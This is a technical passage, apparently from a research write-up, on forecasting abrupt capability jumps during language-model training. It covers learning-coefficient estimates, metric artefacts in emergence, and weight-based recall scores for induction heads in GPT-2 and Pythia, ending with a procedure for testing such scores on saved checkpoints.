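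With a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the region where the loss is below $\varepsilon$ has width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so the coefficient $\lambda$ is $1/2$. With a loss of $w^4$, the width is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ the widths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the flatter minimum has the lower coefficient. In a large network, Hoogland and colleagues estimate the coefficient by taking a random walk through the weights near a checkpoint and measuring the average rise in loss. This requires no list of target pairs and no knowledge of the task.

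They trained a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters and divided its training at the points where the coefficient levelled off.

| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | Common short phrases, using token positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |

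The coefficient fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, before the induction heads appeared. The order was different in a transformer that Hoogland and colleagues also trained, to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its context. That model acquired in-context learning by step 40,000, and the coefficient fell afterwards, until step 320,000. During the fall, the model became worse at handling unusually large inputs, and the researchers found no new ability. For this model, treating a fall in the coefficient as a warning of a new ability would have missed in-context learning and later raised a false alarm.

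The stage boundaries also rely on later data, because Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the whole curve before looking for places where it levels off. A live monitor would have to wait to confirm each boundary. Other seeds gave similar stages, which is encouraging for a future test. Hoogland and colleagues describe the coefficient as an "unsupervised" alternative to progress measures and leave open whether changes in it cause changes in the model. When the coefficient correctly detects a change, someone still has to find out what changed.

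The same model showed an earlier sign in its weights. Between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to write to and read from a shared part of the residual stream, before their attention scores rose. Hoogland and colleagues selected these heads by their later role, but a monitor could compute the same overlap for every pair of heads.

Gopalani and Hu also found signs that do not depend on the solution. Within about 50 steps, their network repeated the same output token around 80% of the time, and its internal vectors at different output positions became nearly parallel. Both effects weakened during the rest of the plateau, before the loss fell. In the language model OLMo-2 7B, the average cosine similarity between such vectors (1 means parallel) fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. This confirms that the effect exists in a large model, but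 does not show that its decline indicates when any particular jump will happen. The form of repetition also varies by task. When the network had to output running totals, neighbouring repeats did not become common, so the researchers had to count the distinct tokens it used instead.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) starts from a different problem, that an average loss can hide jumps. Nanda and colleagues had seen a small example in a network that learned the six output digits of five-digit addition in separate jumps. The jump for one digit, around step 270, was invisible in the average loss because it overlapped with another digit's jump.

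The method of Kangaslahti and colleagues splits the change in loss between two checkpoints by example and by direction in weight space. For an example $x$ and a direction $b$, the main term is

$$\big\langle b, \nabla L(x; \theta_t) \big\rangle \, \big\langle b, \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t \big\rangle,$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at checkpoint $t$. The first factor is how steeply the loss on $x$ changes along $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved along $b$. The full method adds a correction for curvature. It then sums these contributions over training and groups examples whose curves have a similar shape.

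In a transformer learning three-digit addition, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the skill of carrying. At most 51% of the examples in any one group involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best group from the new method. About 36% of the new method's groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

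As described, the method requires a finished training run. It collects directions from checkpoints throughout training and drops those along which the loss rose overall. For each remaining direction, it discards the examples whose loss rose, an average of 2,361 out of 5,000. The formula that dates a breakthrough compares the change in the 100 steps after a point with the change in the 100 steps before it, so even a version run during training would lag by 100 steps. The method may still help with forecasting, because it can find jumps that the loss curve hides, which would give researchers more events on which to test a measure.

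### Jumps that come from the metric

Some jumps may come more from how researchers score a model than from how it learns. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric can make an ability look emergent. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they argue that accuracy and exact match jump sharply with scale, while cross-entropy loss and token probabilities improve smoothly and predictably. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) simplifies the argument to a metric of the form $x^n$, which appears to jump when plotted at only a few points.

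The argument is about model size, but it applies to training time too. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right independently with the same probability, then:

| Probability per token | Loss per token (nats) | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

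Almost any internal measure would rise before exact-match accuracy does. The loss would also fall before then, and a researcher could forecast accuracy from the loss alone. A test of early warning should therefore compare the measure with both accuracy and the loss on the same predictions. In the trigger-token task, that loss is the in-context loss.

The formation of induction heads does not seem to be an artefact of this kind, because Olsson and colleagues saw the change in the loss itself, which is a continuous metric. The objection applies more to the recall score, which turns a smoothly growing margin into a yes or no for each pair. A sudden rise in recall could mean that many margins crossed zero at about the same time. Plotting the margins next to the score would show whether this happened.

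Smooth metrics can mislead in the other direction. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that the probability of the correct option is the wrong metric for multiple-choice questions, because the metric should reflect whether the model can tell the correct option from the wrong ones. It makes a similar objection to the Brier score, which sums, over the options, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth.

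For example, on questions with four options that are equally often correct, a model that always gives the first option 70% and the others 10% each has an average Brier score of 1.02, where lower is better. A model that always gives every option 25% scores 0.75, which is better even though neither model uses the question. A smooth curve might therefore reflect better guessing early in training and real ability only later.

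The same paper, as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), concludes that abilities appear when the pre-training loss reaches a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains when abilities are measured with continuous metrics. If this holds for a given ability, the loss curve is a stronger alternative to recall scores as a predictor. A researcher who knows the tipping point from earlier models can extrapolate the loss to estimate when a new model will reach it, without looking at the weights.

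*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly on a binary metric but gradually on a finer one. A researcher can run a forecasting test without settling that question, as long as they choose the metric before the new runs begin. Otherwise, they could pick the metric that jumps latest, which would lengthen every lead time without improving the measure.

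## Computing recall in ordinary language models

In the simplified transformer of Bietti and colleagues, training forms the induction circuit in three matrices, and the vectors they map between stay fixed. The smallest GPT-2 model has 144 attention heads, and training changes all their matrices and the embeddings. The recall formula still applies to GPT-2, but at every checkpoint a researcher has to decide which matrices to multiply and which vectors to test them on.

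### Products instead of single matrices

The simplified model fixes each query matrix at the identity, so the key matrix alone determines the attention scores. An ordinary head learns both matrices, and its scores depend only on the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, so doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ would leave them unchanged. The key matrix therefore has no fixed list of correct outputs on its own, but the product does. The same is true of $W_V$ and the product $W_O W_V$.

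Let the columns of $E$ be the token vectors and the rows of $W_U$ the output embeddings. For a possible induction head $h$ and an earlier head $g$, the two matrices to score are

$$C_h = W_U W_O^h W_V^h E, \qquad A_{hg} = E^\top (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^h\, W_O^g W_V^g\, E,$$

where the superscripts now label heads. Column $k$ of $C_h$ holds the change in every logit when head $h$ attends fully to token $k$. Copying recall is the fraction of columns whose largest entry is on the diagonal, and it replaces the score for $W_O^2$. In $A_{hg}$, each row belongs to a current token and each column to the mark that head $g$ leaves for a token. Matching recall is the fraction of rows whose largest entry is on the diagonal. It replaces the score for $W_K^2$.

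The scores for these products depend on more than the original scores did. In the simplified model, the marks were fixed random vectors, so a low score for $W_K^2$ meant that $W_K^2$ had not learned its pairs. A low score for $A_{hg}$ could also mean that head $g$ is not yet passing tokens on in a usable form. $C_h$ leaves out values that reach head $h$ through earlier heads, as some did in the image-labelling network of Singh and colleagues.

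A head is also narrower than the residual stream, with 64 dimensions against 768 in the smallest GPT-2. Bietti and colleagues show that two narrow random matrices can store the same pairs as one full matrix if each takes a single gradient step. The interference between two pairs is then of order $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125, instead of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. This may still be low enough for the head to pick out the right token. If a head compared random token vectors along 64 random directions, a token's match with itself would score about 1 and the best of the other 50,256 tokens would score about 0.53, though real embeddings are less well separated than random ones.

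### Embeddings that move

The simplest way to handle changing embeddings is to use each checkpoint's own $E$ and $W_U$. The score then shows whether the network can do the lookup at that point in training, but a rise in the score may come from the embeddings rather than the head.

Mixing two checkpoints can help separate these causes. Suppose copying recall rises from 5% to 40% between two checkpoints. If the new head with the old embeddings scores 35%, and the old head with the new embeddings scores 8%, most of the improvement came from the head. This method fails if the head and the embeddings have changed together, for example by rotating into new directions. Both mixed scores can then fall to chance, and the improvement can't be attributed to either one separately.

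Trained vocabularies also contain near-duplicates, such as the same word with and without a capital letter. If a head promotes "Cat" slightly more than "cat", the recall score counts "cat" as a failure, even if the head ranks the remaining 50,000 tokens far below both. The median rank of the diagonal entry would show this partial success. Aoyama and colleagues measure both accuracy and rank on a model's predictions for repeated random tokens. In the run they plot, accuracy rose slightly later than the mean rank and the prefix-matching score.

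For GPT-2's whole vocabulary, $C_h$ has 2.5 billion entries per head. Restricting the test to 1,000 common tokens cuts this to a million and leaves out tokens that the model has hardly seen. Chance recall is then 0.1%. The restricted score doesn't measure recall for rare tokens, and it misses errors in which an excluded token would have scored highest.

### Normalization and feed-forward layers

Layer normalization centres each vector, divides it by its size and multiplies every coordinate by a learned gain. A researcher can fold the centring and the gains into the next matrix. The division does not affect copying recall, because each column of $C_h$ comes from a single input, and rescaling that input leaves the order within the column unchanged. It does affect matching recall, because a row of $A_{hg}$ compares marks from different vectors, and a mark in a vector twice as large counts half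 as much. Dividing each mark by the typical size of the vectors that contain it, measured on sample text, can partly correct for this, but the size also varies with the context.

Normalization also affects learning. Bietti and colleagues find that when it follows a matrix $W$, the gradient contains only the part of each output embedding that is perpendicular to the current output $Wx$, so training does little to strengthen a pair that the matrix already stores well. They suggest that this gives frequent and rare tokens more similar weight, so recall for rare tokens might lag less than in the simplified model. The effect only matters later in training, because at random initialization the output is nearly perpendicular to every output embedding.

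Feed-forward layers change a token's vector before it reaches an induction head. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) therefore use token vectors taken after the first feed-forward layer instead of raw embeddings. The same vectors can serve as the columns of $E$, but they leave out whatever later layers add. Averaging a token's vector at the head's input over many texts would include those later contributions, but the score would then depend on the choice of texts.

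A feed-forward layer after the head can also remove noise from the head's output. Bietti and colleagues describe one that scores its input against every stored input vector, subtracts a threshold from each score and sets negative results to zero. It then adds up the partner vectors, each weighted by its remaining score. With a threshold of 0.4, a score of 1 for the correct match becomes 0.6, and a score of 0.3 for a stray match becomes 0. A network could therefore copy more reliably than $C_h$ suggests.

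### Positions without a table

GPT-2 learns a vector for each position, so the test for the previous-token head carries over with $W_Q^\top W_K$ in place of $W_K^1$. Many newer models, including Llama and Pythia, use rotary positions instead. They rotate each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so the attention score depends on the two tokens and the distance $\Delta$ between them:

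$$s(\Delta) = x_t^\top W_Q^\top R_\Delta W_K\, x_{t-\Delta}.$$

Since there are no position vectors to test, distances between tokens can serve as the candidates. The researcher takes a pair of tokens, computes $s(\Delta)$ for every distance in a range such as 0 to 255, and checks whether $\Delta = 1$ scores highest. Recall is the fraction of sampled token pairs that pass this test. The test keeps the two tokens fixed while the distance changes, but real attention compares different tokens at different distances, so a head that strongly prefers certain tokens could pass and still attend to the wrong position.

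Small margins are a particular problem here. A head with 64 dimensions has 32 rotating pairs of coordinates, and in the usual design the fastest turns by one radian per position and the slowest by about 1/7,500 of a radian. If all 32 contributed equally and peaked at distance 1, the score at distances 0 and 2 would still be 97% of the maximum. Recall would be perfect, but the head would single out the previous token only if its scores were very large. The fastest pair alone separates neighbours better, since its score falls to 54% of the maximum at distances 0 and 2, but the score rises again to 96% at distance 7. The margin at distance 1 is therefore worth reporting alongside recall.

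Matching recall also depends on the distance between the current token and its earlier occurrence. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, computed similar measures without rotation and again at distances of 5, 10, 15 and 20, and found no significant differences. Their sequences were only 64 tokens long, so longer contexts should be checked separately.

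### Heads that share a job

Several heads often implement induction together. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes a two-layer model with two previous-token heads, two induction heads, and a head that attends to the current token and also seems to contribute. If one head copies half the vocabulary and another copies the other half, each has a copying recall of about 50%, even though together they copy the whole vocabulary.

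Adding up the matrices $C_h$ would capture this, provided the heads attend to the same position at the same time. For matching, the sum should include only the earlier heads, because their marks add up in the residual stream before head $h$ reads them. Each later head has its own softmax, so its attention scores do not combine with another head's.

Experiments on trained models support treating such heads as a group. Song and colleagues shuffled the query–key products among the top induction heads in GPT-2 and several larger models, and the probability of the correct tokens in a copying task changed only mildly. The probability dropped sharply when they used products from other heads instead.

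Song and colleagues also looked for a channel shared by the two kinds of head. They stacked the query–key products of the induction heads and found the directions these heads read from most strongly, keeping 50 directions in GPT-2 and a number equal to a twentieth of the model's width in the other models. They then edited a quarter of all attention heads. Restricting these heads to the shared directions lowered accuracy slightly, while removing the shared directions lowered it heavily. A single matching score for the whole channel might therefore work better than scores for separate pairs of heads, but they did not test how the channel forms during training.

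### Weight measures in a small trained transformer

Song and colleagues also followed a small transformer through training. It had two attention layers with one head each, learned embeddings, layer normalization and rotary positions, but no feed-forward layers. Its width and vocabulary size were both 64. Each training sequence contained the same segment of 10 to 19 random tokens twice, surrounded by other random tokens. Some tokens were much more common than others. They tested whether the model had learned a general rule by using segments of 25 tokens, with all tokens equally common.

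Two of their measures use no token vectors at all. With $W = W_Q^\top W_K W_O W_V$, where the first two matrices come from the second layer and the last two from the first, the diagonal score is

$$z = \frac{\text{mean of } W_{ii} - \text{mean of } W_{ij}}{\text{standard deviation of } W_{ij}},$$

where $W_{ij}$ runs over all entries and $W_{ii}$ over the diagonal. If $W$ is close to a multiple of the identity, every token vector matches itself best. When the average entry is near zero, $z$ is roughly the trace of $W$ divided by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A random matrix of width 64 would score within about 0.13 of zero, and the identity would score 7.9. In a large model, a head with 64 dimensions cannot score much above 8, however wide the residual stream is.

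The diagonal score avoids the problem of moving embeddings, but it weights all directions equally. A head might match tokens well along the few directions in which their vectors differ and still have a low score. The score can also be high when, for a few similar tokens, the largest entry in each one's row belongs to another of them.

The subspace-matching score measures whether the second layer reads from the directions that the first layer writes to. Song and colleagues take the ten strongest output directions of $W_O W_V$ and the ten strongest input directions of $W_Q^\top W_K$ on the key side, as the columns of $V$ and $U$. The score is the largest singular value of $U^\top V$, which is the cosine of the smallest angle between the two subspaces. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space score about 0.7, so the chance level is high. A variant that averages over all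 ten directions has a chance level of about 0.4 and gave similar results. Either score can rise when the layers use the same subspace but the tokens represented in it do not yet match.

Their third measure, the token matching ratio, is nearly the same as matching recall. It is the fraction of tokens whose own embedding gives the highest score through $W$. Unlike Bietti and colleagues' formula, it compares keys for a fixed query, as attention does.

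The model first learned which tokens were common. Around step 2,000, its copying errors dropped abruptly just as the diagonal and subspace-matching scores jumped. Song and colleagues call these scores progress measures, but they report no warning before the jump. This is limited evidence against recall scores, because both scores concern matching. In the simplified transformer, the clearest early rise was in copying, and Song and colleagues did not track a score like $C_h$.

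They also trained models that never learned the rule. When the repeated segments came from a fixed pool of fewer than 740, the model did not learn to copy new segments within 20,000 steps, although with small pools it could memorise those it had seen. The measures behaved as before with a pool of 1,000 but looked very different with a pool of 100. This suggests that the measures respond to the general copying rule and not just to falling training error.

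### Recall-like scores in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of language models with publicly available checkpoints. Two of their scores are similar to matrix recall, although they apply to other kinds of head. One is the succession score, which is for successor heads. A successor head makes the model more likely to output the next item in a sequence, such as "Wednesday" after "Tuesday". To compute the score, they multiply the output embeddings, the head's output and value matrices, and the token vectors after the first feed-forward layer. The succession score is the fraction of pairs in a list of numbers, days and months for which this product gives the correct successor a higher value than any other answer in the list. It is therefore a recall score whose target is the next item instead of the same token.

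Their copy score for name-mover heads, which copy a person's name from earlier in a sentence, is more lenient because it counts a name as correct if it is among the top five logits. For induction heads, they used an attention score instead. Computing recall from the weights of real language models is therefore practical, but these results do not show when an induction head's own matrices learn their pairs.

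Their way of choosing heads would also be unsuitable for early warning. At each checkpoint, they first identified the circuit the model used for a task and then scored the heads in it. They note that circuits found while a model still performs poorly are generally not meaningful, but a warning would have to come during that period.

Induction heads emerged in most of the models soon after 2 billion training tokens. Name-mover heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on the task that depends on them. Individual heads did not always keep their roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head weakened late in training while another head took over its role. Performance stayed stable, as did the model's overall method for solving the name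 task. A recall curve for one head could therefore fall without the model losing the ability.

### When the checkpoints have to start

Aoyama and colleagues give a formula for the number of updates $U$ before induction heads start to form:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}},$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ is their length in tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23%, and doubling the context length reduces it by 35%. Both changes increase the total number of tokens needed. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens.

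They fitted the formula to models they trained themselves and to Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986. They fitted connected straight lines to the prefix-matching curve and took the first bend as the date of each emergence. This method uses the later part of the curve, so it cannot detect an emergence during the training run.

Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for which the formula gives a predicted start of about 390 updates. Public checkpoints exist at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at every thousandth step. Ten of them come before step 390, so they could show an early rise in a recall score, but they would date it only to within a factor of two. Only one checkpoint, at step 512, falls between the predicted start and the 2-billion-token mark, around step 950. The OLMo models are unsuitable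 because Aoyama and colleagues report that their first checkpoint after the start of training comes at 4 billion tokens, probably after the change.

The formula also limits what a recall score can add. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six settings with three random seeds each and found little variation in when induction heads emerged. If seeds matter so little, the weights can add little to a prediction based on batch size and context length. But the checkpoints between 10 and 100 million tokens were 10 million apart, so the experiments could have missed small differences between seeds. Recall may be more useful when the data are unusual, since the formula does not include how often token pairs repeat. In their experiments, when pairs repeated less often, the heads started to form at about the same point but developed more slowly.

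### A procedure for saved checkpoints

The following procedure is for a new training run of a model like the smallest GPT-2.

1. Estimate the start of induction-head formation from the formula and save checkpoints densely before it. For an estimate of 2,800 updates, saving every 50 updates until step 5,600 gives 112 checkpoints after the start.
2. Before training, choose about 1,000 common tokens, the distances to test and the threshold for an alarm.
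3. At each checkpoint, compute the token vectors after the first feed-forward layer and fold the normalization gains into the matrices.
4. Compute copying and previous-token recall for all 144 heads, and matching recall for all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head. Record ranks and margins as well. The matching scores take about 600 billion multiplications per checkpoint, which is seconds of work for a GPU.
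5. Measure prefix matching and the loss on repeated random tokens at the same checkpoints.
6. Repeat the run with other seeds and in settings where induction heads do not form, then apply the forecasting test. Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

The hardest choice is which heads to follow. Picking those with the highest prefix-matching scores at the end of training would use information that isn't available during training. Removing heads from the finished model has the same problem, and as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, it only shows that a head is necessary at that checkpoint. Layer position doesn't reliably identify the heads either. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in the last layer of small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of models with 24 or 40 layers. The heads found in one run also can't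 be reused for the next, because the same mechanism may form in different heads.

A fairer rule scores every pair at every checkpoint and follows the best ones so far. Searching this many pairs raises the best score expected by chance. With 1,000 tokens, a random pair of heads gets one token right on average, but the best of 9,504 random pairs would typically get six or seven. A researcher can check this chance level by shuffling the list of correct answers and searching again. A pair then counts as a candidate only if it beats the best shuffled result at, say, three checkpoints in a row. This requirement delays the alarm by two checkpoints, or 100 updates here, which must be subtracted from the lead time.

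Many heads copy without ever becoming induction heads, so an early rise in one head's copying recall is a weak sign on its own. Waiting until the same head also shows matching recall would give less warning. One compromise is to track how many heads have copying recall above the shuffled level, and to test on new runs whether that number predicts the jump.
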